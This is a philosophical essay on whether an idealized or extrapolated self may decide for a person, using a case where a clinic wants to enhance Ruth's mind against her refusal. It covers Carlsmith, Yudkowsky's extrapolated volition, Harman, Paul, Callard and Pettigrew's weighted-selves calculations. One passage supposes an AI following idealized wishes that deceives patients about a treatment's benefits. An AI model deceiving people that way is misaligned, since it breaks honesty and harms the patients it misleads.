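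This rule works well when someone is about to drink petrol, believing it is gin. He wants to stay alive, and other people can check what is in the glass. The rule has stranger results when a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream and his adviser, having tried vanilla, wants him to have vanilla. Shemmer thinks the adviser could not justify this. Tasting vanilla caused the adviser's preference, but nothing connects vanilla with the man's existing goals. The adviser can't just say that the man would enjoy it, because a desire-based account is supposed to explain pleasure and well-being in terms of desires. And if the adviser claimed that vanilla would give him a particular delight he already knew and wanted, nobody could check that the two experiences felt the same.

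If Ruth's adviser favored enhancement because it would help her do the work she loves, it could explain this to her or her sister. If it favored enhancement because it had discovered how wonderful superhuman thought is, its reason would be like the reason for choosing vanilla. On Shemmer's version of the account, approval based only on that discovery would not show that enhancement was good for her. Tubert likewise argues in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that an account based on advice depends too much on the actual person's psychology to yield reasons unconnected with that person's own motivation.

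Shemmer does not think his version is ultimately satisfactory, and one of his examples shows why. A man hates gay people because of his deepest emotional reactions, not because of any belief. His adviser has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, and now respects gay people and wants the first man to do the same. The first man could only conclude that his adviser had gone mad. Since the adviser can't justify the change to him or to anyone he would trust, Shemmer's version implies that the change would not be good for him, though most readers will think it would be. Shemmer says we must either reject the account or revise our intuitions about well-being.

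The rule that protects Ruth's friendships would therefore also protect this man's prejudice. It seems better to say that giving up his hatred would be good for him even if nobody could persuade him of it. That would not entitle anyone to alter his brain to remove the hatred. A person's inability to ever accept some advice is a weak reason to think the advice is wrong, but it can be a strong reason not to force it on her.

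### Galaxy Joe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been attracted to the view that what someone should value depends on what an idealized version of him would value. If the idealized version has literally full information, it will need far more memory and mental power than any human has. Carlsmith therefore imagines a much more extreme adviser, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls "galaxy Joe".

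Galaxy Joe, an idealized version of Carlsmith, shows Carlsmith the world that galaxy Joe considers ideal. In it, light bounces in complex patterns off tiny mirrored machines that are computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz, but he thinks the short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Carlsmith can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He understands the appeal of the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has become, from Carlsmith's point of view, an alien.

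Some people would object that galaxy Joe is not Carlsmith, but Carlsmith doesn't see why this must matter. Galaxy Joe's attitudes could determine what is valuable for Carlsmith even if they were two people, perhaps because they were psychologically continuous. Learning that they were the same person wouldn't help Carlsmith much either, because he still wouldn't know whether the process that produced galaxy Joe had improved or corrupted his judgment.

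Carlsmith finds it hard to say what separates improvement from corruption. Suppose a novel containing no falsehoods or logical errors reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may call it brainwashing before reading it and will call it a revelation afterward. If idealized attitudes determine what is valuable, no independent truth about value can settle which description is right.

The facts alone do not settle which process to use for idealizing a person, because they do not show how he should resolve a conflict between two things he values. The result might also depend on the order in which he learned the facts. If we use the process he himself prefers, he may have conflicting preferences about it, and he could not be mistaken in his choice. Using the process his idealized self would prefer raises the question of how to idealize him in the first place. Carlsmith adds that a skilled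 brainwasher could make a victim endorse the brainwashing.

That last point limits Ben-Moshe's argument that an ideal self has authority partly because it would endorse deferring to itself. A corrupted self might endorse this just as firmly, so the endorsement gives little support for its authority unless the actual person could also reach it by deliberating, as Ben-Moshe requires. Carlsmith could not reach galaxy Joe's view that way. He also asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a version of the dog with a galaxy-sized brain. It would be strange to give that being much authority over what the dog truly values, and Carlsmith wonders what would make humans different.

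Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are possible advisers, and that it is up to us how far to defer to them. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thought the friend could reject that self, even if every process of idealization led to it.

If so, it may seem that nobody can be wrong about what to value. Carlsmith still thinks people can choose bad means to their ends. He also suggests that it would be a mistake for him to devote his resources to eating bricks, because none of his plausible idealized selves would want this. But if he is free to reject all of those selves, it is hard to see how their agreement could make it a mistake. Perhaps their agreement is best understood as evidence, which he can have good reason to take into account without being obliged to follow it.

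Ruth can treat the model's prediction the same way. One reader pointed out to Carlsmith that people unsure of their values have much to gain from deferring to a process of reflection, while those with firm convictions could lose something worth fighting for. Ruth has firm convictions about her friends, so she has more reason than an undecided patient to be careful about which process she trusts.

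### Approval in small steps

Another reader suggested reaching a wiser self by small steps, with the self at each stage approving the next step. Ruth might trust the judgment she would have after a month of undisturbed reading more than her judgment today. That later Ruth could decide how to improve her judgment further, and the resulting Ruth would decide on the step after that. Carlsmith agreed that deferring to such a process could be reasonable.

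The reader did not expect the method to work indefinitely. Early steps might remove obvious problems, such as fatigue or lack of time. After that, the versions would face hard questions about which changes were improvements, and even the early steps would involve some value judgments.

Small risks of error could also add up over many steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each version of the person has a 95% chance of approving a step that preserves what the previous version cared about, and that later steps can't repair a failure. The chance that twenty steps all go well is then 0.95^20, or about 36%. The first version might be horrified by the last, even if every version sincerely approved of the next.

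Ruth could still authorize the whole series in advance, as a client may allow her lawyer to appoint another lawyer. Her authorization would then give the last version a claim to speak for her, within whatever limits she had set. If she had agreed only to the month of reading, the later versions' approval could not commit her to anything more.

### The same person, a better judge or a chosen adviser

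An adviser might have authority over Ruth because it is Ruth, because it knows better than she does, or because she has accepted it as an adviser. Two more invented characters can help test these grounds. Dr. Lund is a stranger who has spent thirty years studying how people fare after irreversible choices. She understands the procedure, has talked at length with Ruth's friends, and wishes Ruth well. The double began as an exact copy of Ruth, but scientists then enhanced her intellect and made her value mental power more than friendship.

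If an adviser must be the same person as Ruth to have authority over her, Dr. Lund has none. But if Dr. Lund and Ruth's fully informed self would give the same advice for the same reasons, it would be odd if Ruth could ignore it from Dr. Lund but had to follow it from her informed self. The double is not Ruth either, since the two of them could argue with each other. Suppose the scientists had planned to alter Ruth herself overnight instead of a copy. On most theories that tie identity to the living body, the woman who woke up would have been Ruth. Yet if Ruth had heard of the plan the evening before, she would have had no more reason to adopt that woman's values than the double's.

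A defender of Railton could reply that Dr. Lund can only discover what is good for Ruth, whereas Ruth's own informed wishes make it good. This reply has some force, because it would be odd if a stranger's wishes could determine Ruth's good. But the adviser's wishes need to grow out of Ruth's own concerns, and they can do so even if the adviser is not Ruth. Having started out as Ruth is not enough either, since the double's wishes also developed from Ruth's, but through changes that Ruth has no reason to regard as improvements.

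Dr. Lund has a much stronger claim to authority if authority depends on knowledge. Sobel notes that visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and look for people whose tastes are likely to resemble their own. Ruth would be foolish to ignore Dr. Lund just because they are different people. The double also knows what it is like to think with an enhanced mind, which Ruth cannot find out for herself. Ruth could believe the double's description and still reject the double's recommendation, because it depends on values Ruth does not share. Even if Dr. Lund were almost certainly right about what would be good for Ruth, Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss would remain.

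Ruth can give an adviser authority by agreeing to accept the adviser's decision. She could ask Dr. Lund to decide for her, much as two people in a dispute may agree to abide by an arbitrator's ruling. Dr. Lund could then decide within the terms Ruth had set. Ruth could appoint the double instead, though this would probably be unwise. If she appointed neither, neither could order the procedure, however well they knew her.

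But accepting an adviser does not make the advice good. If Ruth chose a foolish adviser, she would not benefit from the adviser's mistakes. The acceptance also has to be real. The clinic could not rely on a yes it got by drugging her, or argue that she would accept the adviser if she were better informed. In the second case, the staff would be relying on another hypothetical Ruth to vouch for the adviser, and they would have to explain why the actual Ruth should listen to that hypothetical one.

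Others may sometimes decide for a person without that person's agreement. Parents, for example, may decide for a child who cannot yet take responsibility for such decisions. Ruth can take responsibility for hers, so the clinic needs her agreement before it lets anyone decide for her, even an extrapolated self that knows better than she does what is good for her.

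## How AI proposals limit the say of a distant self

An extrapolated self may know better than the actual person and still have reasons that the person could never follow. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in his 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition. He suggested that an AI should rely less on an extrapolated wish when the wish is hard to predict, contradicts itself, or would be hard to explain to the person. He called his measures of these three conditions "ad hoc" and expected to replace them.

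### Spread, muddle and distance

Spread is unpredictability in what you would want. An AI might predict only a 30% chance that you'll want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance depends on how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now, and on how firm the steps that led to it were.

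The scale of distance starts at your actual decision, which Yudkowsky called ground zero. You would readily agree with a short-distance wish if someone explained it. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious in retrospect, but only after extended education and argument. A long-distance wish would be incomprehensible to you, not just annoying or outrageous.

Possible reasons for enhancing Ruth fall at different points on this scale. If a scan showed a brain disease that only the procedure could cure, she might agree as soon as a doctor explained it, so the distance would be short. A medium-distance reason might convince her only after several years of study, such as that no human mind can finish the research she loves, and that she cares more about seeing it finished than about staying as she is. A reason based on a good she has no concept of, like whatever galaxy Joe admired in his mirrored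 machines, would be at long distance.

One of the most likely reasons for the extrapolated self to favor enhancement is that it no longer minds losing Ruth's friends, and this reason does not fit the scale of short, medium and long distance. Ruth understands it perfectly well, so the distance isn't long, but she rejects it, so the distance isn't short. It is medium only if education and argument would eventually persuade her, and the scale does not specify whether a process that changes whom she loves counts as education.

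Distance is therefore a poor measure of how much the extrapolated self differs from Ruth. That self could keep all her memories and attachments and still have one wish that she found incomprehensible, or it could have none of them and want something she would easily understand, such as money.

### A stronger no than yes

Yudkowsky proposed that distance, muddle and spread should weaken a positive instruction faster than a warning. In his example, our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake hugely, for no reason we can understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

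If an AI followed this rule, an extrapolated self that said "enhance her" would have little influence unless Ruth could understand why. However, the rule strengthens a future self's warning "no", not a refusal like Ruth's, which is her actual present decision. Yudkowsky wrote that a person's immediate decision counts for something in her extrapolated volition. But if her future self would "predictably shriek in horror", that reaction may outweigh her decision even though that self is more distant.

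The rule could therefore work against Ruth if her extrapolated self said, "You will regret refusing." The clinic would do the same thing whether it was told "enhance her" or "don't leave her unenhanced," but the rule would give more weight to the second because it is worded as a warning. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but suppose that each step of distance leaves a positive instruction with 50% of its weight and a warning with 90%. After three steps, the instruction keeps 0.5^3, or 12.5%, of its weight, while the warning keeps 0.9^3, or about 73%.

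A defender of the rule could reply that we should judge an instruction by how much of the future it closes off, not by its wording. Yudkowsky thought that an AI needs less agreement to keep people out of a narrow range of futures than to steer them into one. Ruling out the procedure today leaves almost everything else open to Ruth, including accepting it next year. But "don't leave her unenhanced" is a positive instruction phrased as a warning, because it rules out every future in which she stays as she is and leaves her only one path.

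This reply works well while the clinic's offer stays open, but less well if the offer expires on Friday or if Ruth has the brain disease, because refusing would then close off futures too. Simply counting possible futures might also favor enhancement, since a superhuman mind could do far more than a human one. It seems better to ask which choice Ruth could later reverse.

### Who would feel the regret

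Only an older Ruth who stayed human could regret refusing, and the clinic could query its model about her directly. If that Ruth will wish at sixty that she had said yes, her disappointment will resemble Fred's when he opens the wrong box, and Ruth has good reason to take it seriously now.

The enhanced successor would not have to live with the refusal, because she would exist only if the procedure went ahead. The extrapolated self would not have to live with it either. If Ruth's refusal horrifies the extrapolated self but the older Ruth would be content, that horror may show only how much their tastes differ.

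Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would treat their later regret as short-distance, much like regret over choosing the wrong box. His example was Fred, who wants to kill Steve but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Fred's later horror would therefore fit a hope he already has. Ruth does not wish to care less about her friends, so her successor's dismay at her refusal would have no such basis in her present hopes.

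### What a friend may do and what an AI may do

Yudkowsky set a much stricter limit between humans, saying that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Humans are unreliable at extrapolating each other's wishes and have a strong evolved tendency to interfere in others' lives for their own good. He allowed exceptions, such as parents and children, but considered them dangerous.

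Humans run Ruth's clinic, so this limit should apply to them. The staff could object that their model predicts accurately, which removes the worry about unreliability. But the tendency to interfere remains, since they choose what to ask the model and what to do with its answer.

Yudkowsky did not extend the limit directly to AI. He imagined giving Fred a genie that would explain why a wish was dangerous but grant it once Fred indignantly ordered the genie to stop arguing. He saw little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him, and concluded that humans and genies need different precautions. The example supports refusing to grant a dangerous wish, but not doing something to a person who has refused it. Ruth is asking only for the clinic to leave her alone.

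He had once wanted to rule out an AI affecting people without their consent in even the smallest way, but by 2004 he was no longer certain. He guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would lead to a bill of rights, but he declined to write one into the AI's starting instructions because he expected to get some of the rights wrong. Under his proposal, Ruth's right to refuse enhancement would depend on the decisions of extrapolated selves, whose authority she disputes.

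Yudkowsky also guessed that the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they ought to develop their own philosophies. But withholding the reasoning from Ruth would remove the protection he thought friends should give each other, because she couldn't hear the argument and still disagree.

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky moved the rule that favors warnings out of the core proposal, along with his other rules about agreement and influence, though he allowed that they might return. He wrote that he had confused finding out what people want with designing a pleasant world for them to live in. Rules that demand wide agreement might suit such a world, but they could also make it too hard for people to correct the programmers' first attempt. He did not abandon the idea of favoring warnings, since he still wrote of "long-distance vetoes" near the end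 of the paper.

### When one person's extrapolations disagree

A person's outlook changes over time, so an extrapolation that starts from Ruth at thirty may give different advice from one that starts from her at fifty. Sobel called this the problem of too many voices. As crazy88 and Muehlhauser explain, choosing one starting time would be arbitrary, and it would take a substantial argument to show that all the versions would agree. Combining their views would require comparing how strongly each version wants things, which is as difficult as comparing the wishes of different people.

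Extrapolations from the same moment can also diverge, which Yudkowsky called spread. He wrote that someone who has not decided what kind of person to become may have spread in hundreds or even millions of other decisions. He thought a wish to be better could sometimes reduce it. In his example, you can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia.

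Suppose the clinic runs its model of Ruth 100 times, varying what she reads and whom she talks to, and she accepts in 55 runs and refuses in 45. This would be an example of spread. If every run showed that she would long for a greater mind after refusing and miss her old life after accepting, it would be an example of muddle. The two people who result from division could each live the life they chose, but the versions of Ruth who accept and refuse can't, because only one of the futures will happen.

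Yudkowsky did not want an AI to settle such disagreements by guessing. If spread and muddle became too great, the AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down. In a later explanation quoted on the online forum LessWrong, he said that an AI working from one extrapolated human "should only act on the coherent parts". If reflection could reach several conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing among them. By this standard, the clinic should do nothing to Ruth and leave its offer open, so in practice her refusal would stand.

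Arbital applies similar thinking to someone with circular tastes in pizza, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer her all three at once, point out the circle and ask again, or let her choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. It would be less helpful to give pepperoni to a vegetarian because she would enjoy the taste most. Similarly, the pleasure the successor would take in her new mind doesn't cancel Ruth's commitment to her friends.

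Disagreement among the extrapolations protects Ruth only because it leaves the AI without a clear instruction. If her extrapolated self accepted in all 100 runs, she would lose this protection, even though the actual Ruth refused just as firmly. Even unanimous runs can be misleading, because they may share a bias, such as the change in values that Agar expects a vastly greater intellect to cause.

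### Idealized wishes in recent work on AI

Recent writers disagree about whether an AI should aim at idealized wishes. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) rejects the assumption that there is a "true and deep" set of values to discover, and cites CEV as an example of this assumption. It grants that careful versions of CEV allow for great uncertainty about the result, but objects that they still give the idealized volition precedence.

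In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) had already questioned the search for an objective that everyone's better self would endorse. They argue that societies whose members want different things hold together because they have ways to resolve conflicts. Their argument is about groups, but Ruth could make a similar one. A rule requiring the clinic to get her consent would settle her conflict with the extrapolated self without anyone deciding whose values are deeper.

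*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that philosophers dispute whether all sufficiently intelligent minds would reach the same values. If they would, that would be another reason to trust Ruth's extrapolated self. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should support human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. It emphasizes more immediate goals and allows for people pursuing different ones.

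Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, keep the idea of an idealized target but limit what it can justify. They want AI to be competent within constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which even extrapolated wishes could not override. For example, patients may stick to a treatment better if someone exaggerates its benefits, and idealized people might approve. An AI that followed CEV would then deceive the patients, but one that followed these constraints would not. At Ruth's clinic, the constraints would forbid the staff to trick her into saying yes, but would not clearly forbid an honest use of force, except where the law requires her consent.

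In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the observation that AI systems help shape what people come to want. They propose that an AI should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within certain constraints on its influence. One constraint, reflective endorsement, allows an AI's policy only if the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end, would stay below a set limit.

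The clinic would pass that test if it enhanced Ruth by force and her successor was delighted, and also if it left Ruth alone and she was content in old age. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and how far an AI may shift a person's preferences, which could rule out the forced procedure, but they leave open how strict the limits should be.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to judging an AI by hindsight. In negligence cases, courts ask what someone could have known when he acted, and Großmann thinks we should likewise judge an AI against a target fixed in advance. Otherwise an AI could change people's values and then look successful by the new ones. On this view, a successor's gratitude would not show that the clinic had done what Ruth wanted. But someone still has to specify the target, and Großmann stresses that human values conflict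 and change.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preferences an AI should follow when a person's moral preferences change. An AI should take account of some changes and perhaps ignore others, depending on why they happened. Later preferences deserve more weight if they come from fuller deliberation. Ruth's clinic would therefore need to know why the model predicts a yes, not just that the prediction is accurate.

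Some proposals avoid the problem by asking the actual person to reflect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses conversations with a language model to help people work out their values before an AI acts on them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people for their judgment right away and again once they have seen the consequences. Asking twice is sensible for everyday advice, which people can stop following if it turns out badly. After radical enhancement, however, Ruth's successor would be the one giving the second judgment.

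*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also supports reflection, with a proof that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to benefit from refining its values if doing so is not too burdensome. This gives Ruth some reason to spend a month reading before she makes up her mind, but much less reason to accept the procedure, which may replace her values instead of refining them.

### Identity in these proposals

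Most of this work describes how preferences change without asking whether the same person has them before and after. In Kanwal and Tran's model, identity is one layer of a person's preferences, made up of lasting commitments to act in keeping with who she takes herself to be. This is close to what DeGrazia calls narrative identity. The model treats the starting and ending preferences as one human's, so it assumes numerical identity without arguing for it.

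*Future You* (2025) describes a system that lets people talk with AI-generated versions of themselves from decades in the future. The system is meant to strengthen what psychologists call future self-continuity, which is how psychologically connected someone perceives herself to be to her future self. That perception can grow without any change in the actual connection. The clinic could let Ruth chat with a simulation of her successor until she felt very close to it, but the real successor would be no more likely to keep Ruth's friends.

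LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* addresses the question more directly, presenting extrapolation as a theory of what "right" means. According to this theory, what is right for a person at a given moment depends on extrapolating from her mind as it is then. If a pill made you want to kill people, killing would not become right for you. Your altered self would just want something other than what is right. Similarly, the clinic could not make the procedure right for Ruth by making her successor like it.

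The theory could still count against Ruth's refusal, because the clinic's model also starts from her present mind. Whether the model's positive answer matters depends on how the model reached it. Under the theory, an argument is valid only if it meets conditions that the person would endorse for telling valid arguments from things that merely change her mind. A year of reading might meet Ruth's conditions, but she might see a change that made her indifferent to her friends as much like the pill.

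This gives the actual Ruth a role without settling whether she and the extrapolated self are the same person. The theory requires only that the extrapolation start from Ruth and proceed in ways she would endorse. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2004 that an extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self".

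## Decision models for people whose values will change

The clinic's staff have a simpler argument than any appeal to an extrapolated self. They can tell Ruth that if she has the procedure, she will be glad she did. Suppose they are right, and the successor would prefer her new life to Ruth's without being confused or deceived. People often choose on this basis. Someone may have two job offers, one that pays well but requires eighty-hour weeks and one that leaves time for her family. She may picture both lives, see that she would be glad she chose the second, and take it.

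In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) tries to work out when it is a mistake to reason that you should do something because you will be glad you did it. One evening, she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she did, and this reasoning seemed sound. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason the same way, correctly predicting that she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. She should still wait, because her life will go much better if she does.

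Harman thinks the young mother can later admit that things would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life that contains this child. Before she conceives, though, there is no child for her to love, so she does not yet have the reason that will later make her preference reasonable.

In another of Harman's examples, parents must decide whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, which would let him hear. If they decline, he will probably become a happy adult whose friendships and interests have been shaped by deafness, and they will be glad that he is who he is. Harman thinks their gladness would be reasonable but would not show that they should decline the implant now. She also believes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear. She acknowledges that this claim is controversial, but her point about the parents' later gladness does not depend on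 it.

The staff's argument needs a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be no less informed and no worse at judging value by then, you should have that preference now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs. The aim of belief is always truth, so a well-informed later belief is a good guide to what to believe today. Harman argues that preferences are different because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love and what you are like, and both can change.

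Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime is closer to Ruth's case, since it involves no new person to love. Harman likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others would call her laziness. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value those changes. She admits that "I'll be glad I did it" sounds more convincing here, but thinks it fails for the same reason. By a change of identity in such cases, she means a change in character and personal history, not in numerical identity. Her reply to the staff therefore works even if the successor is Ruth.

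Later gladness can still be evidence that a choice was right. Working on the paper was the better choice, which is why Harman should do it and why she would be glad she had. The evidence loses its force when the gladness comes from a new attachment, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Ruth's successor might well be glad for the second reason, because she could not wish for Ruth's mind, just as Ruth could not wish to be a stranger.

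Ruth may also be glad if she refuses, so the same reasoning would support both accepting and refusing. The staff could answer that the successor would be *more* glad. Harman considers a similar proposal and rejects it with the example of Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child so much that she would be gladder to have had it than to have been prudent. Her greater gladness would reflect how strongly parents love their children, not how good the decision was.

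### Choosing by values one does not yet hold

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) raised a more basic doubt about whether people can know enough about such futures to compare them. A transformative experience, in her sense, teaches people something they could not learn without having it, and changes what they care about. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives the examples of becoming a parent, moving to a new country, falling in love and learning that one has a terminal illness. Under decision theory, people should choose what they most prefer, but the theory doesn't specify whether to use their preferences from before such an experience or after it.

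Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and are delighted, but they say you can't understand what it is like until you try it. Paul suggests deciding instead by whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. You can rationally accept if you want to discover this, and rationally refuse if you don't.

This view allows Ruth to refuse because she has no wish to find out what superhuman thought feels like. But it makes her refusal sound like a lack of curiosity, when her main reason is that she expects her successor to care little about her friends. She can count that as a loss without being able to imagine superhuman thought.

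Harman (2015) replies in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman who could not imagine motherhood could still decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what mothers say about its value. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they may be reporting only that they are glad their own children exist. Ruth has no witnesses to rely on, since nobody has undergone radical enhancement. The same objection would apply to the first patients, whose praise for the procedure might express only that they were glad to be who they had become.

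Some people deliberately pursue values they lack. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls this aspiration. Suppose Tom takes a course on modern music, which he does not yet enjoy. He can already give a partial reason, perhaps that a friend loves this music and he suspects he is missing something. His full reason is the music's value, which he will grasp only if the course succeeds. Callard calls a reason with these two sides proleptic.

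Callard adapts a puzzle about self-creation from Galen Strawson. If Tom's new love of music follows from values he already had, he has only discovered who he already was. If it doesn't, it seems to have happened to him rather than being his own achievement. Callard resolves this by giving the later self authority over the earlier one. The aspirant, she writes, "looks up to that self, tries to understand her". Tom's present efforts succeed or fail by the standard of the music lover he is trying to become, although that person does not exist yet.

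This comes closer than Paul's view to what the clinic needs, because it lets a self who does not exist set a standard for one who does. But on Callard's account, people acquire new values through their own work, not passively, as they might get an ulcer or an inheritance. Teachers and parents can help with this work but typically cannot do it for them. Ruth is not trying to become her successor, so on this view she doesn't have to measure herself by the successor's standards. Tom wants the procedure, but if an implant supplied his new values overnight, even he would receive them much like an inheritance.

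Aspiring to new values also doesn't guarantee that they are good. A recruit may sincerely struggle to share the outlook of a cruel sect. The believer he hopes to become would see his remaining doubts as failures, though they may be the best thing about him. We need some standard other than the later self's to judge whether he should be trying at all.

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Most people who expect their values to change still have to make decisions before that happens. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew struggled for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he thought parenthood might change his values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he treats a person as something like a company whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self, as chief executive, makes the decisions but should make them on behalf of the whole company.

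He first rejects some simpler answers. One is that a person's deepest preference never changes. For example, someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a steam train at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along. But it is hard to say what unchanging preference could lead someone to avoid parenthood beforehand and treasure it afterwards. Another answer is to ask which set of values the person would prefer to have, but that preference may change along with the others.

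Pettigrew's own answer is a weighted average. For each life that Ruth's choice could lead to, she asks how much each self who would exist in that life values it. If these utilities are U₁ to Uₙ, the value of the life is α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ, where the weights α add up to 1. If she is unsure what a choice will lead to, she multiplies the value of each possible life by how likely she now thinks it is, and adds the results.

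His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. She would value the conservation job at 6 throughout her life. She now values a police career at 2, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But police training tends to make people value conformity, and after it she would value the career at 18. The police career has the higher overall value if her later self in that career gets more than a quarter of the total weight. At exactly a quarter the two jobs tie, since 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 18 = 6.

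Pettigrew finds few rules of rationality that fix how much weight a person should give to past and future selves, but he suggests giving more to those more closely connected with the present self through shared memories, beliefs or values. A past self who made sacrifices for the present one may also deserve some weight. Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who gave up evenings with friends for years to prepare for a life in music and has just decided she would rather study physics. He thinks she owes her earlier selves some consideration, because her university place depends on what they gave up. Parfit, by contrast, doubted that he would have any reason to keep paying to save Venice once he had stopped caring about it.

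Pettigrew gives two arguments against requiring equal weights, though they would seem fairer. First, a person may share almost nothing with the self she will be in fifty years, and would feel alienated from a decision that counted that self as much as her present one. Second, equal weights can make it rational to adapt to almost anything. If someone in an oppressive society could either reduce the oppression a little or train herself to enjoy it a great deal, the training might score higher on average. Pettigrew calls this conclusion monstrous. A milder version of this problem would arise at the clinic, where a procedure could score well simply by producing a successor who was easy to please.

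### Ruth's choice in numbers

In a simple version of the weighted approach, both selves score both options. Suppose the present Ruth values refusing at 10 and enhancement at 4, while her successor would value them at 2 and 12. If the present Ruth has a weight of 1 and the successor a weight of *w*, refusing scores 10 + 2*w* and enhancement scores 4 + 12*w*, so enhancement scores higher only if *w* is greater than 0.6. If *w* equals connectedness, and each stage of treatment preserves 80% of Ruth's remaining connections, enhancement scores higher after two stages (*w* = 0.64) but lower after three (*w* = 0.51).

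Pettigrew's model gives a different result because it does not count the successor's score for refusing. If Ruth refuses, the successor will never exist, and her later self will be an older Ruth who stayed human. Suppose the older Ruth would also value her life at 10. Refusing then averages 10 whatever the weights are. Enhancement averages (4 + 12*w*)/(1 + *w*), where *w* is the successor's weight relative to the present Ruth's, and this exceeds 10 only if *w* is greater than 3. If connectedness sets the weight, *w* can never be more than 1, so refusing scores higher.

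Pettigrew uses an example about two menus to defend ignoring what the successor thinks of the life she escaped. The first menu comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and chocolate ice cream even more, but the dessert is sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and the dessert is ice cream. With either menu you will end up preferring ice cream, but you should choose the first because you will love what you get. He concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" always rests on the wrong comparison, and that we should instead compare how much the successor would value her life with how much the older Ruth would value hers. Harman would still count gladness as evidence, even in her example of the paper and the movie, where Pettigrew thinks the reasoning is bad without further premises.

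The result also depends on how many selves the successor counts as, which Ruth's present attitude to the successor does not determine. Suppose each year of the successor's life is a separate self with a weight of 0.51, the figure for three stages. After five years their combined weight is about 2.6, and enhancement is still the worse choice. After six it is about 3.07, and enhancement is narrowly the better one. Pettigrew allows that a self may last for years, from one change of values to the next, in which case the successor might count only once. He also assumes that every possible life contains the same number of selves, which would be false if enhancement let Ruth live for centuries.

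All these calculations assume that we can compare one self's utilities with another's. A utility scale has no natural unit, so Ruth's 10 and her successor's 12 can be compared only if they are on a common scale. If the successor's unit were worth twice as much, the successor's scores would become 4 and 24, and the threshold in the simple version would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Enhancement would then win even after five stages. A superhuman mind might enjoy everything more intensely, or it might only use larger numbers to describe its enjoyment. As with Mary's fifth child, a very strong preference may be weak evidence of which life is better.

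Setting the weight equal to connectedness is another assumption. Pettigrew proposes no such formula, and he thinks the values that bear on the decision matter most. A successor who remembered Ruth's whole life and shared her taste in novels could still disagree with her about friendship, which is what is at stake. A count of all their connections would then give the successor too much weight.

Pettigrew also suggests that a future self should lose weight as her values move further from the present self's, so that a more extreme successor does not automatically win. This works only if her weight falls fast enough. In his model, a successor who valued enhancement at 110 instead of 12 would prevail with a weight of just over 0.06. The rule would have to reduce a fanatically contented successor's weight almost to zero to protect Ruth, and Pettigrew does not say exactly how fast the weight should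 fall.

The answer can change even with how finely someone describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines adopting a girl called Sophie. If he considers only whether he adopts, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1, so he should adopt. If he separates futures where Sophie is an introvert from those where she is an extrovert, and gives three of his selves equal weight, adopting falls to 0 and he should not adopt. This happens because his later selves become fonder of whichever kind of child they come to expect. Pettigrew thinks he can deal with the problem, but it gives Ruth reason to be suspicious if the staff present her with a single number.

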